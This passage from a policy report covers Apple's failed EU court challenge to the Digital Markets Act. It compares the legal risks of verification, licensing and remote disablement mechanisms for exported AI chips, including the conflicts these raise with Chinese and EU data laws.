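Apple also challenged a requirement to give rivals' products free access to the same iPhone features that its own products use. According to *Legal Corner* (2026) by FSFE, a campaign group that supports the requirement, Apple argued that it was disproportionate and violated the company's right to property. The EU's General Court dismissed Apple's case in July 2026. The court's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the judges ruled this challenge inadmissible because the requirement was not the legal basis for designating Apple as a gatekeeper,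 so they did not decide whether the requirement was lawful. LB.ua's *Суд ЄС відхилив позов Apple проти нових технологічних правил блоку* (2026) reported instead that they had rejected Apple's argument about fundamental rights.

After the ruling, Apple repeated that the Act threatens "decades of privacy and security protections", according to Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules*. It had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. Reporter.gr's *Ήττα της Apple στο Ευρωπαϊκό Δικαστήριο για App Store και iOS* reports that Apple is separately contesting a €500 million fine over the App Store. Apple has also withheld its new AI version of Siri from EU users, blaming the Act. The courts have largely not tested Apple's security argument.

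Although the Digital Markets Act does not cover AI chips, it shows that a government can order a company to loosen a lock that serves its business. A chipmaker whose lock enforced American export law would have a better defence, but European officials might object if the same lock also kept out competing software.

### Comparing verification, licensing and disablement

The risk ratings below are inferred from rulings about other kinds of property, assuming that a foreign company owns the exported chip.

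| Mechanism | Main legal objection | Closest court rulings | US legal risk for exported chips | Legal risk for chips used at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and usage verification | It may be an unreasonable search or expose trade secrets | Phone location data (2026) and hotel records (2015) | Low | Low for location, moderate for detailed usage reports |
| Operating licence | Officials may lack statutory authority or judge what customers compute | Film censorship (1965) and source code (2000, 2001) | Low if it is a condition of sale | High without a new statute, moderate with one |
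| Remote disablement | It may take property without payment or a fair hearing | Seizure of a yacht (1974) and the building freeze (2002) | Moderate, especially for chips already sold | High |

An operating licence differs less from remote disablement than it appears to in the table, because refusing to renew the licence also stops the chip. An owner who knew about the licence when buying the chip has a weaker complaint, but could still demand reasons and a hearing. With verification, officials have time to provide both, because the chip keeps working while they investigate.

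### When two governments disagree

A chip that complies with American law can still break the law where it operates. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese company with legally purchased Nvidia chips might therefore need Beijing's permission to send location or usage records to the US Commerce Department. Beijing showed that it takes the issue seriously when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. Sending the records to Nvidia instead of the Commerce Department might avoid that ban, but other Chinese rules on data exports could still apply.

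In Europe, a chip's serial number and location would rarely count as personal data, but a log identifying the chip's users would. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with European law. European security rules that take full effect in December 2027 will require many digital products to limit their exposure to attack. A regulator could argue under these rules that a remote off-switch is an unnecessary weakness, though nobody has tested that argument in court.

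The Supreme Court stated in 1987 that American courts can order a company to produce evidence even when foreign law bans its disclosure. Judges may consider the other country's interests, but the company can still face penalties in both countries. In 2018 Congress largely settled a similar dispute over Microsoft emails stored in Ireland by requiring American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Providers can challenge some demands that conflict with foreign law, but no comparable procedure exists for chip reports.

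Chipmakers could avoid some legal conflicts by collecting less data. A landmark server inside the EU could check a European data centre's chips and send Commerce only a yes or no, with no customer information. Collecting less data would not help with an operating licence, because one government might order the issuer to stop renewing it while another ordered the issuer to continue.

Sometimes a company's only option is to withdraw the product. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in the UK, after reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to give access to encrypted data. A chipmaker could likewise stop selling in a country whose rules it could not meet. But that would not resolve the conflict for a data centre that had already installed the chips and needed its next licence within a month.
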